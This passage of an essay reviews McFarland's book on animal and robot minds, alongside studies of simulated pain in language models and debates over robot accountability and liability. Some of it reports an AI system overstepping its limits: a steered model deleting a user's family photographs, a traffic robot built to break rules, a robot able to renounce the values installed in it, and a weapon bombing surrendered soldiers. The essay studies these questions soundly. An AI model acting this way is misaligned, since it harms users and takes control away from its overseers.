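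Suppose, with another set of invented numbers, that the robot has a hunger deficit of 30, a food cue of 1 and a thirst deficit of 35 with no drink in view. Without extra hormone, *a* is 0.1 and the motivation to eat is 33, so the robot leaves to look for a drink. Just after a bite, the extra hormone raises *a* to 0.26 and the motivation to 37.8, so the robot stays with what is going well and takes another bite.

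Lewis and Cañamero compared this robot with three others whose *a* never changed. They ran each version ten times in an arena with plenty of food and drink, and every robot survived the full six minutes. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 100, the robot with the hormone averaged 39.7. The robots with *a* fixed at 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6 averaged 49.8, 33.3 and 27.1 respectively, so a permanently high setting kept discomfort lower than pleasure that came and went. The hormone did change how the robot behaved. It stayed with a resource about as persistently as the robot with *a* at 0.35, but it pursued less-needed resources only about as often as the one with *a* at 0.1.

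In a second arena, a box hid the food from the drink. The robots with *a* fixed at 0.1 almost always died, because they left each resource too soon, while the robots with the hormone died in half of their runs. A third experiment added hormone whenever a robot ate or drank, regardless of how much the robot benefited. From all three experiments, Lewis and Cañamero concluded that pleasure helps a robot manage its needs, even when the pleasure has nothing to do with satisfying them.

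The hormone level is explicit in McFarland's sense, since it is stored in memory and the motivation rule uses it. But no part of the program is designed to maximise it, so the robot does not choose in the way the hedonic view describes. The experiment shows that a signal with some of the effects of pleasure can be useful to a machine, and perhaps shows why animals would have evolved one. It cannot show that the signal feels like anything, since the robot would have behaved the same way if the designers had called the hormone a persistence signal.

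### Points against pain in language models

Unlike rats and the Nao robot, language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the trade-off method for them, citing Cabanac's experiments among others. They told nine models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In one version, they told the models that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and gave its intensity on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran each prompt 50 times, and when it mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

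Three of the nine models made a clear trade-off with the ranked pain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the 3 points when the pain was slight and mostly gave them up once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the slightest pain, which Keeling and colleagues think may be an effect of safety training. When the researchers described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them again despite "excruciating" pain, so it may have misinterpreted the scale.

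Cabanac's men were in pain when they decided to stand up, but the models only read a sentence about pain. A closer human comparison would be asking a man how long he would sit against a wall for 3 francs. He could give a sensible answer from what he knows about pain, without being in pain. Keeling and colleagues allow for a similar explanation, in which a model represents how pain motivates people but is not itself motivated by it. They say their experiment is not a decisive test for sentience, and that looking inside the models could help decide between the explanations.

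In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) examined the internal processing of language models and also altered it. At each step, a language model's processing consists of a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for sentences about painful situations and subtracted the average for control sentences, such as those about fear, anger or the feel of clothes on the skin. After some cleaning up, this produced a "pain direction", a pattern they could add to a model's processing while it ran. They found one in all 25 models they tried. Adding it while the models responded to neutral prompts made them write that they were worthless or failures, though they seldom mentioned a body.

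They then gave models a choice of two buttons. For the main tests they used a version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they had first trained not to deny having feelings. If the added pattern worked like pain and the model chose according to the hedonic view, the pattern should have made it press a button described as relieving its pain more often, at least when relief had no drawback. Instead, the model pressed that button in 56 per cent of trials with the pattern and 86 per cent without it. The pattern also made the model delete a user's family photographs in 75 per cent of trials when the other button did nothing, even though deleting them offered no relief. Without the pattern, it never deleted them.

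The two larger models pressed the relief button again more often when something was still disturbing their processing, whether or not it was the pain pattern. In trials where the button came with some harm, they pressed it again 24 to 72 per cent of the time if the first press had removed the pain pattern, and 88 to 97 per cent if it had secretly changed nothing. This looked like relief-seeking, since an animal might also stop seeking a painkiller after finding one that worked. But when Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the test with a random pattern of the same strength, the gap was nearly as large, at 52 percentage points against 58 for the pain pattern. Without this comparison, one could easily have taken the result for evidence of suffering.

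A fairer test would let a model discover relief for itself, as Dickinson and Dawson's rats discovered the value of sugar water. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes giving a model three buttons without telling it what they do. The buttons would change the activity that researchers suspect is pleasant or unpleasant. Tagliabue and colleagues tried some unlabelled off-switches and found no relief-seeking with those either, though they attach caveats to some of these negative results.

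### Asking whether it knows

These button tests don't address the second half of McFarland's definition, that the agent "knows it". Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested something close to that by adding the pain pattern to three models and asking them whether anything had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotion in it, or nothing. He also showed each model its own altered answers without the pattern, because a model could infer from gloomy text that someone had interfered with it. A report would count as evidence of access to the state itself only if it went beyond what the model could infer from the text.

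The largest model, again Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern switched on while the models answered made little difference. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of reports. Yet a simple statistical classifier, applied to the models' activity just before they answered, could still tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The pattern also still affected the largest model's choices. When it had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29 per cent with the sadness pattern.

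If the added pattern were pain, these models would be like Dennett's sleeper, whose behaviour changes because of something the sleeper doesn't know about. They would fail the second half of McFarland's definition. But the button tests give little reason to think that the pattern is pain, so there is no good evidence that these models meet either half. The results also come from fairly small models with an artificial state. Ferrara notes that larger models, in which other researchers have described some introspection, might answer differently.

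A correct report would not be enough either. After Ferrara gave models a little extra training, they named the added pattern correctly on every test task. He then trained a smaller Qwen model to report six patterns, including pain and fear, but it did poorly on new ones. When asked in the wording used in training, it called sadness "pain" every time, called music "joy" and reported no change for calm. When one of Cabanac's men says that his legs hurt, we believe him partly because he can also describe aches that nobody has taught him to name. A model would have to do at least that before its report could count as evidence that it "knows it", and a dog cannot report anything in words.

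## The traffic robot and who is to blame

McFarland opens and closes the book with a humanoid robot that directs traffic and the moral panic that surrounds it. Bullock, in Times Higher Education, uses the case to ask whether such a robot could ever replace a person, and whether it, rather than its designer, could be culpable if it made a fatal error. In chapter 8, McFarland asks the second question bluntly, "Who is to blame, the robot or its designer?" (p. 188).

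Suppose, for example, that an ambulance comes up behind a line of waiting cars. The robot waves it through against the signals, and the ambulance kills a cyclist whom the robot hadn't noticed. If the robot were an automaton like the type-I sheepdog, we would blame whoever designed or maintained it. A human officer would have to answer for the decision himself. McFarland asks what the robot would need in order to be accountable in the same way.

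### Values of its own

McFarland thinks an accountable robot must have values of its own and be able to adjust them by learning. Motivational autonomy is not enough, because the watchman chooses between its patrol and the charger by a rule that its designers wrote. According to Lerner, McFarland also suggests that designers might let the robot step outside its programmed ways of making decisions, so that it could "take the initiative" and "break the rules" when necessary. A good officer does this when he sends an ambulance through a red light.

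If a near miss leads the traffic robot to give cyclists more weight, the robot must already count near misses as bad. If it learned that too, it must have used some earlier standard to do so. In Dennett's account, McFarland concludes that the learning must depend on some "immutable" values that the robot has from the beginning. The robot might start out valuing human life, for example, and learn from experience how much delay to accept for the sake of safety.

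Lerner asks how the robot would know when breaking a rule is necessary. Its designer could list the exceptions, such as letting an ambulance through when its siren is on and the crossing is clear. The robot would then only be following a longer set of rules, and any mistake in them would be the designer's. The type-II sheepdog robot may have worked this way when it left the lame sheep behind. Without a list, the robot must judge from its values and what it can see, and sometimes it will judge badly. McFarland offers little more than the hope that "its values would be such that it would not do anything stupid" (p. 198).

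Lerner's question is a good reason to keep such a robot away from busy crossroads, but a weaker reason to deny that it could be accountable. Human officers misjudge things too, and we blame them when they could have judged better. To be accountable, the robot would have to be capable of good judgement, but not infallible.

Dennett objects to the immutable values. He thinks an engineer could build a robot able to undo even these, though he accepts that doing so might be unwise. He suggests that a robot might deserve punishment or reward only if it had "the dangerous capacity to renounce the values we installed in it".

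Dennett is right that this is possible. McFarland's argument shows that the robot must always have some value by which to judge the others, but not that it must always be the same one. Suppose the robot starts out valuing human life, smooth traffic and obedience to the police. After a dangerous order, it might use the first two to reject the third. Years later it might reject smooth traffic because of a value it has acquired since. Eventually none of the original values might be left, even though the robot always had some values.

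It is hard to see who would buy such a robot, though. A city doesn't want a traffic officer that might stop caring whether people get run over, and McFarland himself rejects designs that nobody would buy. If Dennett is right about what accountability requires, buyers will favour robots that aren't accountable.

### Does it matter where the values came from?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot every ability a moral agent needs, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its own values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent came to have these abilities.

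They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful reflection, that she values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, like Ann, endorses her values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

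Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is more like what happened to Beth than like the way people ordinarily acquire their values. Beth, unlike the robot, had values to lose. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it has no power to get rid of, and he counts these as "compelled" too. Hakli and Mäkelä add that learning would not free the robot, because without an aim, such as increasing a score, it would have no motivation to learn or do anything else. Its engineers choose that aim, and the robot seems unable to shed it.

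McFarland's immutable values are compelled in this sense. Suppose the traffic robot waved the ambulance through because its designers had made saving lives an immutable value. On McFarland's view, starting with such a value allows the robot to develop values of its own and so become accountable. But the same value undermines the robot's responsibility for the cyclist's death on Hakli and Mäkelä's account, because the decision was based on a value the robot could not give up.

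Their argument is less effective against the robot Dennett describes. If that robot could have renounced the value of saving lives, and has kept it after ten years at the crossroads, then under Mele's definition the value is no longer compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives up nearly everything he believed in to become a peace activist. They doubt we could even imagine a robot doing this. But they have already granted the robot the ability to adopt whichever values it finds best supported by reasons, and a robot with that ability should be able to do what the mercenary did.

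They expect the objection that genes and upbringing shape people as well. They reply that outside causes remove autonomy only when they are of the wrong kind, and that a robot's values necessarily come from such causes. Yet people also have values they can't shed. Many parents could not stop loving their children whatever they did, and they never arranged to be that way. Under Mele's definition, a value can be compelled without another agent compelling it, so this love seems compelled too. A mother who lied to the police to protect her son would then not be fully responsible for the lie, which few people would accept. So having some immutable values can't be enough to rule out McFarland's robot.

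### The responsibility gap

If the robot can't properly be blamed, there may be nobody who can. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) quotes a well-known example that Robert Sparrow gave in 2007. An autonomous weapon, with full knowledge of the situation, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers didn't intend this and may have been unable to foresee it, and the officer who ordered its use had no control over the decision. Sparrow thinks we can't hold the weapon responsible either, because it can't suffer and so we can't punish it. The gap arises when a machine is independent enough that no human controls its decision, but it lacks something that blame requires. Some philosophers deny that the gap exists.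 Alex Leveringhaus, for example, argues that the users are responsible because they knowingly took a risk.

Champagne and Tonkens propose to close the gap with a "blank check", meaning that before anyone switches the robot on, some person publicly accepts the blame for whatever it does. A chief of police could do this for the traffic robot, and would then think harder about whether to deploy it. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that it isn't fitting to blame someone who has done nothing wrong, even if they volunteered. He seems right about blame, but the chief's promise could still oblige her to resign or compensate the cyclist's family.

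### Whom people blame

Philosophers tend to think it absurd to blame a robot, but many other people don't. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people in the United States about "Jarvis", who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of twelve versions of the story. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions. He either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either many people fell ill or rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about the pollution and wanted it.

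Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company. With the variation due to other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4 per cent. Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it. They also ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company, though on average they didn't agree that any of the three wanted the pollution.

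The participants had read that Jarvis knew, so when they agreed that the robot knew, they may only have been repeating the story. In a more informative test, Stuart and Kneer let participants choose weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis "knew" in scare quotes or merely "had information". They were no more likely to choose these for the robot than for the human.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real victims make people look for a human who is really responsible. The reversal is shaky, though, because it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

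A second experiment, reported in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), gave 347 people a similar story about one of three robots, each aware of a 20 per cent chance of pollution. The simplest robot had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. The second also had those concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor. Participants judged the second and third robots more reckless and blameworthy than the first, with no clear difference between those two.

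So adding something like emotions did not make people blame a robot more, although McFarland's rule of thumb for having a mind requires subjectivity. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a robot once it can understand other minds. But their second robot differed from the first in several ways, and people may have blamed it simply because it knew what pollution was. When the robot was more sophisticated, participants also judged the company less reckless and its use of the robot less wrong. They seemed to blame the company less as well, but that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

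Under current American law an AI system can't be a defendant, so any blame people place on it has to go to someone else in court. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36 per cent of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Victims can lose all compensation as a result, because one American doctrine denies it to a victim who is even slightly at fault.

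### Who has to pay

European law gives a clearer answer than McFarland does, at least about who owes compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. If the traffic robot was defective and caused the cyclist's death, its manufacturer would be liable, and the robot could not be, because it is the product.

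EU countries must bring their laws into line with the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market from that date. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by the law firm Reed Smith, reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The EU has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

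In many countries, manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they released the product. That would be hard to argue for a robot designed to break rules, since anyone could foresee that it would sometimes break the wrong one. But a manufacturer can be liable without having done anything wrong. The directive therefore ensures that someone can be liable for the cyclist's death, but it leaves open whether anyone deserves blame for it.

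### The epilogue

The epilogue returns to what it would take to credit an animal or a robot with a mind. According to Lerner, McFarland has little hope that science will solve the philosophers' problems, because the data fit almost any of their theories. Lerner takes the closing paragraphs to suggest that whether we attribute minds to animals and robots will in the end be a matter of social convention. Bullock thinks McFarland blames an "alienist" chauvinism for our reluctance to accept that robots could have minds, and expects it to fade as we come to regard robots and some animals as "us", despite their "alien lifestyles". Dennett takes the book's larger conclusion to be that the evidence is not yet in, even about Border.

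On both Lerner's and Bullock's readings, people who start to count robots as "us" will also change their conventions about minds. The readings differ over whether this change would correct a mistake. On Bullock's reading, ruling out robot minds is chauvinism, so we are wrong to do it now. On Lerner's, we are no more wrong now than a country is for driving on the left before it switches to the right.

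Dennett's reading is harder to combine with Lerner's. "Not yet" implies that future evidence could settle the matter, but if the data fit every theory, no evidence could. Each may be right about a different part of the question. Experiments can provide more evidence about whether an animal uses explicit representations, as those with the crows and the wooden screen did, but it is much less clear what experiment could show that an animal has subjectivity.

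Bullock complains that McFarland turns to sociology only in his final sentences. This leaves readers to work out how alien a creature's way of life would have to be before we doubted that there was "something that it is like" to live it, meaning that the creature had any experience at all. Bullock adds that such creatures might doubt the same about us. This is a serious problem for the idea that minds are a matter of convention, because if these creatures agreed that human beings feel nothing, each of us would know they were wrong.

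Convention might work better for blame, which is a social practice. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that praise and blame respond to how people behave, because we can't observe their reasons directly, and that they mainly train people to follow moral rules. A robot that reliably followed those rules could therefore be morally responsible by the standard we apply to one another. McFarland's view is almost the reverse, since he wants an accountable robot to be able to break rules. Blaming a robot might also achieve little. Gogoshin thinks blame changes people's behaviour because disapproval hurts, and it would not hurt a robot without feelings, so we would need other ways to hold it to account.

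A convention can settle who pays, as the European directive does without reference to minds, but it is much less able to settle who deserves blame. Hakli and Mäkelä grant the robot a mind and still deny that it is responsible, so their argument would hold even if everyone agreed that the traffic robot had a mind. That agreement could also help the manufacturer. If people excuse a company more readily when its robot seems cleverer, a public that saw the traffic robot as one of "us" might not ask what its designers had done wrong.
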